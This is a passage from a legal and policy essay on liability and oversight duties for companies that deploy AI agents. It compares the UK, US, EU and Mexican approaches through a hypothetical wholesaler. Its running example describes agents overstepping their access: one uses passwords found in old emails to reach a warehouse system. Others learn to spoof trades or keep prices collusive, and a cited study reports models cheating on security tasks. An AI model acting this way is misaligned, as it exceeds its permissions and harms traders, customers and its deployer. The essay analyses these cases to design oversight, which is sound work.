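A limit, unlike an instruction, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If Calder writes "do not use other people's passwords" in the agent's instructions, the agent may still use one. If Calder's software attaches only approved passwords to the agent's requests and blocks the rest, the agent can't use a password it finds in an old email. Instructions help somewhat. In Kouremetis (2026), *Every Model Cheats*, telling models not to cheat on security tasks reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. At that rate, a company relying on the instruction alone would still have a problem about one time in twelve.

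Approved passwords would have stopped the operations agent completely, and an equally simple control would prevent the trading agent from spoofing. Spoofing requires an order that stays on the exchange long enough for other traders to see it. Calder could limit its agent to orders that trade immediately or lapse, so other traders would never see them waiting. This limit would prevent a market maker from doing its business, which is posting visible quotes, but a wholesaler that buys a few shares with its spare cash would lose little beyond sometimes paying a slightly worse price.

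The pricing agent is the hardest to constrain. A ceiling of $11 would protect the clinics, but Calder has no commercial reason to choose it, and a regulator that imposed it would be setting prices. Calder could instead adopt the slower setup under which prices drifted down in experiments by Bichler and colleagues. The agent would then react more slowly to a shortage, though, and nobody has shown that prices would also drift down in the glove market.

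Limits also include a way to stop an agent altogether. EU trading rules require a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm's compliance staff must be able to use it themselves or always be in direct contact with someone who can. Knight's router, for example, went on trading while staff searched for the fault, and they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly.

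How well a kill switch works depends on what happens after the agent is shut off. When Calder turns off its trading agent, the orders disappear and the harm ends. When it turns off its pricing agent, the website still has to show a price. If the software freezes the last one, the gloves stay at $12, at least until a rival notices that its price cuts no longer bring retaliation. Calder therefore needs to choose a fallback price in advance, and a bad choice can be expensive, as it was in *Quoine*.

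A deployer breaches the duty to constrain an agent if it gives the agent powers that the job doesn't need, or leaves a necessary power without a sensible limit. The operations agent needed to place and track orders, so giving it access to years of email would be a clear breach. Too tight a limit also causes problems, because an agent that must ask a person before every step saves little work, and the person soon approves everything without reading it.

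### Reasonable procedures as a defence

British law imposes a similar duty concerning fraud. Under an offence in force since September 2025, a large organisation is criminally liable if an associated person, such as an employee or contractor, commits fraud intending to benefit it. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. Prosecutors don't have to show that any manager ordered or knew about the fraud, and the fine is unlimited.

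The organisation has a defence if it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. Government guidance groups these procedures under six headings, including risk assessment, due diligence and monitoring. A company will rarely be able to show that it was reasonable not to assess the risk at all.

It makes practical sense for the company to prove what it did to prevent fraud, because it knows what it did and has the documents. Otherwise, a prosecutor would need to search the whole organisation for procedures that might not exist.

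However, the offence would rarely cover an AI agent, because a person has to commit the fraud first. In the Law Commission's example, an autonomous system sends false statements to investors. If nobody at the company reads the statements, nobody has been dishonest, and the company has no fraud to prevent. If an employee reads them, sees that they are false and lets the system continue so that the company can raise more money, the employee may have committed fraud, and the company would then need its defence.

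To solve this, Parliament would have to describe the conduct itself, for example as sending investors false statements that would be fraudulent if a person knowingly sent them. Adding software to the list of associated persons wouldn't be enough, because fraud requires dishonesty and a court would still have to ask what the software intended. An offence defined by conduct would cover cases like Calder's, and the defence would protect a company that had sensibly tested, monitored and limited its agent.

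### What British regulators already expect

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law alongside other bodies, has turned the general duties into instructions that a small business can follow. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) begins from the position that a business is responsible for an agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies it. It then gives four steps:

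1. Tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions, and don't exaggerate what it can do.
2. Train the agent to respect customers' rights, and test it before launch. If a supplier provides the agent, check that the supplier has done this.
3. Check its results regularly, with a "human in the loop" to catch mistakes.
4. Fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

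A business using an agent to handle refunds would build in the legal time limits and any extra rights its own contracts give customers. Someone with suitable experience would regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent repeatedly failed to apply the shop's longer return period, the business would rewrite the agent's prompts or change the workflow.

The phrase "human in the loop" often means that a person approves each decision before it takes effect, which would probably leave a business with little reason to use an agent. In its examples, the CMA asks only for regular review, which takes much less work but lets some mistakes through.

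A business that follows the steps can still be liable. The CMA warns repeatedly that the business is responsible if its agent does something illegal, and the fine can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. A careful business may well be treated more leniently, but the guidance offers no defence comparable to the one for the fraud offence. The guidance also concerns consumers, so it wouldn't cover Calder's sales to clinics.

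The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether the firm built it or bought it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

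This is possible even when the model is opaque. A manager can know that an agent is allowed to move up to £5,000 without approval, and who can stop it, even if they cannot explain how it chooses a payment.

The FCA relies largely on existing rules. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points to the Consumer Duty, under which firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and to requirements to monitor customers' outcomes and fix problems. Firms must also establish how customers authorise an agent's transactions. In separate guidance, the FCA describes several ways for consumers to do this, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance for the agent to act within. Preset limits are more practical for an agent that trades forty times a day.

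The expectations also cover firms whose *customers* use agents. Albu reports that such a firm should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability it would take on by doing so. If Calder were an ordinary retail customer in Britain, its broker would have reason to ask about the trading agent before the first order, and Calder's staff might not have thought about the question until then.

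### Schwartz's duty for "gullible" pricing programs

None of these rules deals well with the pricing agent. In *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, Gregory Schwartz (2026) designs a duty specifically for pricing software, but he starts with the programs that follow a price increase instead of those that lead it. He observes that marketplaces such as Amazon and Walmart give their sellers simple programs that copy a competitor's price. The seller chooses which competitor to copy, how far above or below that competitor's price to go, and a minimum and maximum price.

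Schwartz calls such programs "gullible" because they follow a rival's price up without checking whether a lower price would earn more. If Amazon's Project Nessie raised a price and another shop's program copied it, the increase would hold, even though the other shop had neither agreed to it nor intended it. A human seller would usually notice when the strategy went wrong, and no person would have matched the price of that biology textbook all the way to $23 million.

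Under his proposal, a company that uses software to set prices based on its competitors' prices would have to take reasonable care that the software isn't unreasonably prone to follow prices above the competitive level. He compares this to proposals to make companies liable for software that hackers can easily take over, since in both cases someone has put into use a program that outsiders can manipulate. The company's intent and knowledge would be irrelevant, so the duty would also cover a seller who chose a predictable program hoping for higher prices but left no evidence of that hope.

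Schwartz classifies a program as gullible if it reacts to competitors but can't respond to *deadweight loss*, the value that disappears when a high price prevents sales that would have benefited both sides. Suppose a kettle costs a shop $20 to supply, and the shop would sell 100 a week at $30 but sells only 70 at $40. The 30 lost customers would each have paid at least $30 for something that cost $20, so at least $300 of value is lost every week. A program that copies a rival's $40 price can't detect those 30 lost sales, but one that sometimes tries a lower price and checks its profit might.

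Schwartz thinks Congress would probably have to create the duty by amending the FTC Act. The FTC already uses its power over unfair practices to penalise companies that fail to protect customers' data, but he considers pricing software too unlike the practices that power usually covers. He would also leave enforcement to the FTC, because allowing private lawsuits would greatly increase the number of enforcers of an untried duty. The FTC wouldn't have to pursue thousands of small shops, since the duty could also cover the few marketplaces that supply the programs. Industry standards would be evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive evidence.

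One of three objections Schwartz considers is that a duty of care might deter small sellers from using software that helps them compete. He answers that most small sellers use software provided by their marketplace, and that marketplaces earn money from sales, so they have good reason to supply better programs if the legal standard is predictable.

Sellers might also move to a few outside suppliers, whose similar programs could collude more easily. He replies that the market is already concentrated, that suppliers can easily do better than pure copying, and that the danger from similar programs is largely speculative.

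Schwartz takes most seriously the objection that nobody can say exactly where gullibility begins. A trained program may respond to lost sales in some situations and not in others, and only experiments would show which. He would therefore start with a narrow rule that condemns only programs with no check at all for deadweight loss. He believes this rule would still cover nearly all the programs currently available on the marketplaces he examined.

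The narrow rule answers the last objection well, but it makes the second harder to dismiss. Schwartz assumes that no agent can yet work out collusion for itself, but the language-model agents that Fish and colleagues tested did. If the duty led a thousand shops to replace a crude copying program with the same language-model agent, prices could rise.

Calder's agent would pass the narrow test, because it tracks its own sales and profit and can respond when a lower price would earn more. If its rival used a program that only copied Calder's $12, the rival, not Calder, would be in breach.

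## Whether such duties should replace proof of knowledge

Under Schwartz's proposal, nobody would need to ask what a seller knew about its pricing program. Some competition lawyers see the law moving that way for AI in general. Mehra, Ramesh and Mishra, in *Will machines take the fall?*, describe a shift in India from asking whether a company meant to collude to asking "Did you control the system that colluded?" The case for replacing proof of knowledge with oversight duties has four premises:

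1. Claimants and prosecutors can seldom prove that a deployer knew its agent's strategy.
2. If liability depends on knowledge, a deployer does better by not looking.
3. Deployers can reduce the risk by testing, monitoring and constraining their agents.
4. A court can see whether a deployer did those things.

The change would make little difference to the supplier's negligence claim, which already doesn't require knowledge, or to the clinics' civil antitrust claim, which fails because there was no agreement. It would matter for securities fraud, the federal hacking law and most crimes.

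### How often claimants can prove knowledge

Courts have decided too few cases about AI agents to show how often claimants can prove knowledge. The first premise is plausible for an agent's first weeks, when only people who read its logs are likely to know. It becomes less plausible with time, because after a year Calder would have 250 days of trading records, a return on cash that somebody reported to the directors, and perhaps a query from the broker.

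However, if a company assigns nobody to read these records, there will be plenty of evidence of what the agent did but very little of what anyone thought about it. Whether the first premise is true therefore depends partly on how companies respond to the rule.

### What a deployer saves by not looking

In the earlier illustration of Hand's formula, an agent has a 5 per cent chance of doing $10 million of harm in a year. Monitoring costs $100,000 and cuts that chance to 1 per cent. Now suppose the victims have to prove that the company knew what its agent was doing. They succeed in 5 per cent of cases if the company didn't monitor, and in 60 per cent if it did, because monitoring produces reports, alerts and emails. (Both percentages are invented.)

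Without monitoring, the company expects to pay 5 per cent of 5 per cent of $10 million, or $25,000. With monitoring, it expects to pay 60 per cent of 1 per cent of $10 million, or $60,000, plus $100,000 for the monitoring itself. It saves $135,000 a year by not monitoring, although monitoring would cut the total cost to everyone from $500,000 to $200,000.

| Rule | Company's expected cost without monitoring | Company's expected cost with monitoring |
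|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it knew | $25,000 | $160,000 |
| Negligence | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $200,000 |

Under negligence, a company that doesn't monitor pays for the harm, because on these figures failing to monitor is careless and monitoring would have prevented four in five accidents. A company that monitors has taken reasonable care, so it pays only for the monitoring. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm whether or not it monitors. Monitoring is cheaper for the company under both rules.

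The 60 per cent is the most doubtful of these numbers. A company that switches its agent off as soon as it sees it misbehave hasn't knowingly done anything wrong, so victims should be able to prove knowledge only if the company saw the problem and let the agent continue. But the result doesn't depend on that figure. If victims could prove knowledge in just 5 per cent of cases whether or not the company monitored, it would still pay $105,000 with monitoring and $25,000 without. Monitoring is more expensive for the company mostly because the harm it prevents falls on other people, and the evidence it creates adds to the difference.

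Under the knowledge rule, monitoring would be worthwhile for the company only if victims of unmonitored agents proved knowledge in at least 32 per cent of cases. Raising the damages would not help. If the law tripled them, the company would expect to pay $75,000 without monitoring and $280,000 with it, so not monitoring would save it $205,000 instead of $135,000.

Few managers would do this calculation on paper, and one who did would create useful evidence of recklessness by recording a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million loss to other people. The incentive probably works less explicitly, in a budget meeting where nobody wants to spend $100,000 on a system that a lawyer has described as a source of evidence.

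Companies also have their own reasons to monitor. Knight lost its own money and PocketOS lost its own data. A company would monitor even under the knowledge rule if doing so saved it more than $135,000 a year in such losses. The incentive not to monitor is strongest for agents like Calder's pricing and trading agents, whose misconduct makes money for the deployer.

Negligence and strict liability both depend on victims noticing the harm and suing. On these figures, negligence encourages monitoring only if victims of unmonitored agents recover in more than 20 per cent of cases. For strict liability, the threshold is 25 per cent. A hospital will notice if its records disappear, but a trader probably won't notice paying four cents too much for a share. A duty that a regulator can enforce is therefore more useful against spoofing than against deleted databases.

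### Whether deployers can reduce the risk, and whether a court can tell

The third premise holds better for some of Calder's agents than for others. Simple limits would have stopped the warehouse login and the spoofing, but nobody has an equally good way to constrain the pricing agent.

The cost of reducing the risk matters too. If monitoring cost $450,000 a year instead of $100,000, the total cost with monitoring would be $550,000, which is $50,000 more than without it. A sensible company would then choose not to monitor, and a duty to monitor would waste $50,000 a year. Negligence law allows for this because it requires only reasonable precautions, but a regulator's fixed list of required precautions might not.

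As for the fourth premise, some breaches are easy to see, because it is clear whether Calder tested the agent before launch and whether anyone had the job of reading the log. Whether the test was good enough is harder to decide, and the two sides' experts will disagree about it as they do in medical cases. That is still easier than deciding what a treasurer believed in March, because experts can examine the test and its results directly.

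But the company holds these records. Calder's supplier can't see whether Calder tested anything and will normally find out only by suing. A regulator can inspect earlier if it has the power and enough staff. The premise is therefore true only if the duty comes with a right to see the evidence.

### Punishing people who didn't know

All four premises treat proof of knowledge as a way to identify the responsible company. The law also uses it to decide how much blame someone deserves. Convicting a treasurer of market manipulation for never checking the trades would treat carelessness as cheating.

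Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the best reasons for asking about a defendant's actual state of mind concern human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant had some awareness of how threatening the messages were, because a looser test would have discouraged other people from speaking. Software has no freedom to protect and doesn't fall silent for fear of prosecution, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend state-of-mind tests to it.

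Ayres and Balkin are right that software has no freedom to lose, but they also insist that the people and companies using AI should answer for it, and those people can be sent to prison. If a treasurer could go to prison for what a trading agent learned by itself, a cautious treasurer would never use one. Their argument is more convincing when the defendant is a company and the penalty is money.

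### The cost to useful automation

Businesses may respond to wider liability by not using agents. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) cites a 2020 survey in which 43 per cent of companies that planned to adopt AI, but hadn't yet, named liability as an external obstacle; none ranked higher. The Commission used this to support new liability rules, reasoning that companies dislike legal uncertainty. The survey is six years old and doesn't show whether a clear duty would reassure those companies or deter them.

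Strict liability can lead a company to drop an agent that does more good than harm if much of the good goes to outsiders. Suppose the agent in the table earns its company $150,000 a year. Under strict liability it costs the company $200,000 even with monitoring, so the company drops it. That is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if the agent also saves customers $100,000 through lower prices, its total benefit is $250,000, and dropping it leaves everyone together $50,000 worse off. Under negligence the company would pay only $100,000 and keep the agent. A duty of reasonable care is therefore the safer choice where outsiders receive much of the benefit, though it leaves victims uncompensated if the remaining 1 per cent risk materialises.

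### Small companies

Bathaee worries that strict liability and detailed transparency rules would both favour large companies. He points out that starting a bank in the United States can take a year or more and require permission from at least two regulators, whereas several famous technology companies began in garages. Under strict liability, if one accident could ruin a smaller company, only companies with large balance sheets may dare to use an agent.

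Adjusting the duty to the risk is part of the answer. A wholesaler whose agent might cause $40,000 of harm has no reason to spend $100,000 on monitoring. For Calder's trading agent, an evening email with two percentages would provide most of the monitoring needed.

Small companies, however, may have too little money for liability to make them monitor their agents. Suppose the company in the table has only $1 million. It can't pay more than that for any harm, so without monitoring it expects to lose 5 per cent of $1 million, or $50,000. That is less than monitoring costs, so neither negligence nor strict liability gives it a financial reason to monitor. A regulator could change this by fining companies that don't monitor, even if no harm has occurred. If it inspected a quarter of such companies each year, the fine would have to exceed $200,000 to make monitoring worthwhile. Compulsory insurance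 might also work, since an insurer that has to pay the full $10 million has good reason to insist on monitoring.

### Paper compliance and hindsight

If a company can meet a duty by producing documents, it will produce them whether or not anyone reads them. Calder, for example, could buy a monitoring package that emails the treasurer every evening, and the treasurer could file the emails unread. Mehra and colleagues advise companies to keep clear records of their design choices, monitoring and human oversight, and suggest that governance may matter as much as outcomes in fast-moving AI markets. This is sensible advice for a company, but a court that took it too literally would excuse any failure if the company had enough documentation.

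According to Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities* (2026), American prosecutors assessing a company's compliance programme in a criminal antitrust case already refuse to accept measures that are merely "ceremonial", and they ask whether the company made a genuine antitrust assessment before deploying an algorithm. Mexico's scheme for certifying compliance programmes requires companies to include AI and pricing algorithms in their risk assessments. PYMNTS's *Certification of Compliance Programs in Mexico* suggests that monitoring, auditing and periodic review are perhaps the best evidence that a programme works.

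A regulator could also ask for an example of monitoring that led somebody to change or stop the agent. If a company has run an agent for two years and can't find such an example, it probably isn't reading its own reports. A more direct check would be to insert a harmless fake violation into the log and time the company's response.

Hindsight creates the opposite risk, that courts will condemn careful companies. After a $10 million loss, a 5 per cent risk looks obvious. The judge sees the one company in twenty that had an accident, not the nineteen that ran the same agent in the same way without trouble. A legislature can reduce this risk by listing the necessary precautions in advance and protecting companies that took them. But the list may be out of date within months if developers release more capable agents, so somebody would have to keep revising it.

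### Whether the developer should carry the duty

A developer can sometimes fix a problem once for all its customers. If 1,000 companies each spend $100,000 a year watching for the same fault, together they spend $100 million a year, so a developer that could remove the fault for $5 million should do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law, which is largely work for developers. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) states that essential liability gaps remain for AI agents, especially for model developers.

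The Cato Institute defends developers even when the user is an individual who knows nothing about securities law. It argues that legal advice about one known activity costs less than a programme to guard against every possible violation. This is plausible when someone asks a chatbot to help with a questionable trade, but not when an agent has learned to spoof without being asked, because a user who doesn't know about the spoofing wouldn't know to ask a lawyer about it.

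It would probably be better to give each party duties over what it controls. Only the developer can change how the model learned, and it is much better placed to train the agent not to use passwords it finds. Calder, however, was the only one who knew that its old emails were full of passwords. A duty on deployers would be unfair if it made Calder answer for the agent's training, but Calder has no good reason to escape responsibility for the passwords in its emails.

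### Bathaee's sliding scale

Most reformers would still consider state of mind. Under Bathaee's proposal, how much a claimant must prove depends on how transparent the agent was and how closely people supervised it.

| | Transparent agent | Opaque agent |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | The ordinary tests of intent and causation apply | Using an agent without understanding it is evidence about intent and about what harm was foreseeable |
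| Less supervision | Looser tests, based on negligence in deploying, testing or watching the agent | Broad liability, with the deployer bearing the risks of the agent's opacity |

Where an agent is both opaque and unsupervised, liability depends only on whether it was reasonable to deploy it at all. If it was not, the deployer is liable even for effects it neither foresaw nor intended. Bathaee rejects strict liability as a general rule but accepts something equivalent for the most dangerous uses, such as medical procedures. Where the legal test concerns a company's reasons, he would shift the burden of proof to a company using an autonomous, opaque agent, which would have to justify what the agent did.

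Calder's trading agent is opaque and nobody watches it, so Calder would face broad liability for the spoofing. If the treasurer read an evening report, a claimant would have to show that relying on the agent was unreasonable or address the treasurer's intent. Supervision therefore reduces a company's liability under the scale. The company in the earlier table would expect to pay $500,000 without monitoring and no more than $200,000 with monitoring, even if it lost every case.

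The transparency half of the scale is less useful now, because companies can't fully explain the language models they rent, which puts nearly every modern agent in the right-hand column. Bathaee would also ask whether harm was a conceivable, rather than foreseeable, result of using an opaque agent. After the incidents of 2026, almost any harm an agent could do with a password is conceivable, so this test would exclude very little.

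Bathaee also treats some careless supervision as wilful blindness. In his example, a trader whose program keeps placing and cancelling orders may suspect spoofing, and would be wilfully blind if he then failed to monitor or limit the program. Suspicion and a failure to look do not meet the *Global-Tech* test. Bathaee's scale would work better if he classed this trader as negligent or reckless instead.

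### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin would have courts stop inquiring into actual states of mind when harm is done through AI. A court could instead presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Alternatively, where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the court could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Higher standards that the law already imposes, such as those for professionals who manage other people's money, would still apply.

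The two methods can give different answers. Suppose Calder had tested its trading agent carefully and found no problems, and the agent spoofed anyway. The presumption would treat the agent as having intended to mislead other traders, and a court that attributed this intent to Calder would find it liable for deliberate manipulation. Under the reasonableness test, Calder would not be liable at all. The reasonableness test is fairer. It also fits the paper's main argument better, because it concerns people's conduct and doesn't require a court to invent a mental state for software.

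Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Their reform would sometimes impose a higher duty on people who use AI agents. A treasurer who carelessly placed one misleading order by hand would not be liable under Rule 10b-5, but a treasurer whose unsupervised agent placed it could be. One justification for the difference is that a person's careless mistake usually happens once, while an agent that has learned a profitable trick repeats it many times. That justification isn't enough in criminal law, but their general rule has no exception for criminal cases.

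They also suggest a *safe harbour*, a set of precautions that protects anyone who takes them. In their copyright example, a company that installed reasonable filters against copying would have a defence, and courts would no longer have to compare each output with each original. They compare this to the Senate bill that the Cato Institute criticises, which has a similar defence for AI providers. A version for deployers would protect Calder only if it had checked its trades. It would also solve much of the hindsight problem if the law specified the reasonable steps.

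### Presumptions in the EU's withdrawn directive

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was more modest. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but the directive would have made two things easier to prove.

The first presumption applied when a company disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system. The court would then presume that the company had breached its duty of care, as the evidence was meant to prove.

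The second was causation. The court would presume a link between a company's fault and what the AI system did if the claimant met three conditions:

- The company had breached a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the system's output.
- The output had led to the damage.

For users of high-risk systems, the relevant breaches included failing to monitor the system as its instructions required. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. The company could rebut either presumption, and neither applied to criminal liability.

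One of the Commission's examples resembles Calder's warehouse login. If a company breaches a duty to limit where an AI system operates, and the damage happens outside those limits, the breach probably influenced what the system did. A failure to file paperwork would not have the same effect. At least for causation, the presumption therefore gives companies more reason to impose real constraints than to produce documents.

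The rule on evidence had a gap because it covered only evidence that the company had. The presumption of breach would apply if a treasurer defied a court order to produce the log, but not if the treasurer had never kept one. Closing the gap would have required a separate duty to keep records, which the AI Act wouldn't impose on Calder.

The directive failed for political reasons before any court could apply it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* says one of Parliament's own committees had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued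 that it would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. Her argument has some merit, because the directive left each country to define fault for itself. But without the directive, each country also decides how a claimant proves fault and causation, so the rules are no less fragmented.

### Negligence in Mexican antitrust

Mexico may apply a negligence standard to pricing software. Its new competition authority, the National Antitrust Commission, began work in October 2025. Baker McKenzie reports that the commission's head of investigations announced in May 2026 that it would consider a negligence-based standard for hub-and-spoke cases involving outside platforms. A software provider could then be liable for failing to prevent collusion between its customers, even without proof that it intended any.

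This statement still only describes what the authority may do, and it concerns the software's supplier. It might apply to Calder's developer if three glove sellers used the same agent, but it wouldn't cover an agent that learned by itself to punish price cuts. *Mexican law unequipped to prosecute self-colluding algorithms, enforcer says* (Vasant, 2026) reports a senior enforcer's view that Mexican law can't deal with an algorithm that learns to collude without human help.

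A separate amendment to Mexican law may matter more. Authorities used to treat an exchange of information between competitors as a possible aid to a cartel, so they also had to prove an underlying agreement. Palacios, Ramírez and Rodríguez (2026), in *Antitrust Insights from the CNA's First Six Months*, explain that exchanging information to fix prices is now a violation in itself. The authority expects this change to be particularly useful in cases about pricing algorithms. It wouldn't affect Calder, though, because Calder's agent only reads prices that its rivals post online.

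According to Baker McKenzie, Singapore's authority holds companies responsible for foreseeable antitrust harm from their algorithms, including those developed by others. India's authority wants to hold companies accountable for algorithms they use for economic benefit. These statements address who is responsible and what state of mind the authority must prove, but liability still requires a violation. In 2019, for example, Brazil's authority investigated airlines over alleged algorithmic pricing and closed the case because it found no evidence of an explicit agreement, and tacit collusion isn't illegal there.

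### Keeping knowledge for crimes and multiplied damages

Under a *split regime*, prosecutors would still have to prove knowledge, or whatever state of mind the offence requires, and claimants would have to prove it to recover damages beyond their actual loss. Compensation, repayment of profits and ordinary civil penalties would require only that the deployer breached an oversight duty and its agent did something the law prohibits.

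Parts of American law already use a split regime, including the SEC's negligence charge under section 17(a)(3) and California's limits on punitive damages. Adopting one for AI agents would extend it to conduct it doesn't yet cover, such as fake sell orders that deceive sellers.

A split regime brings back some of the incentive not to monitor, because monitoring can still produce evidence of knowledge. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that a company pays for the harm if it was negligent and pays triple if it knew. Without monitoring, it expects to pay $500,000 in ordinary damages and another $50,000 for the 5 per cent of cases in which the victims prove knowledge, or $550,000 in all. With monitoring, it spends $100,000 and expects to pay $180,000 in triple damages, or $280,000 in all, so monitoring is still far cheaper. Lawmakers could increase the difference by making clear that a company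 that finds a problem and promptly stops it doesn't count as having known.

Reserving multiplied damages for knowing violations has a drawback, however, because multiplying damages both punishes violators and makes up for violations that nobody detects. Suppose spoofing earns a company $40,000 and regulators catch one such company in four. If a company that gets caught only has to repay the money, spoofing companies pay $10,000 and keep $30,000 on average. Removing that profit would take a total payment of $160,000 from each company caught. A civil penalty of that size would only leave the average spoofing company where it would have been if its agent had traded honestly, though it might look like punishment for something nobody knew about. A split regime therefore needs civil penalties larger than the gain, even for companies that were only careless.

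In antitrust, the split would widen liability but also lower some awards. Federal law now triples damages in successful private cases regardless of what the defendant knew, so a company that joined an unlawful arrangement through carelessness would pay less than it does today.

In the earlier example, Calder's treasurer read the log at the end of March, when spoofing had earned $10,000, and let the agent earn another $30,000. Under a split regime that triples damages only for knowing violations, Calder would owe $10,000 for the first period, because it should have checked sooner, and $90,000 for the second. The clinics would still get nothing for the $12 gloves, because a legislature would first have to decide which pricing strategies are unlawful, as Harrington and Schwartz propose in different ways.
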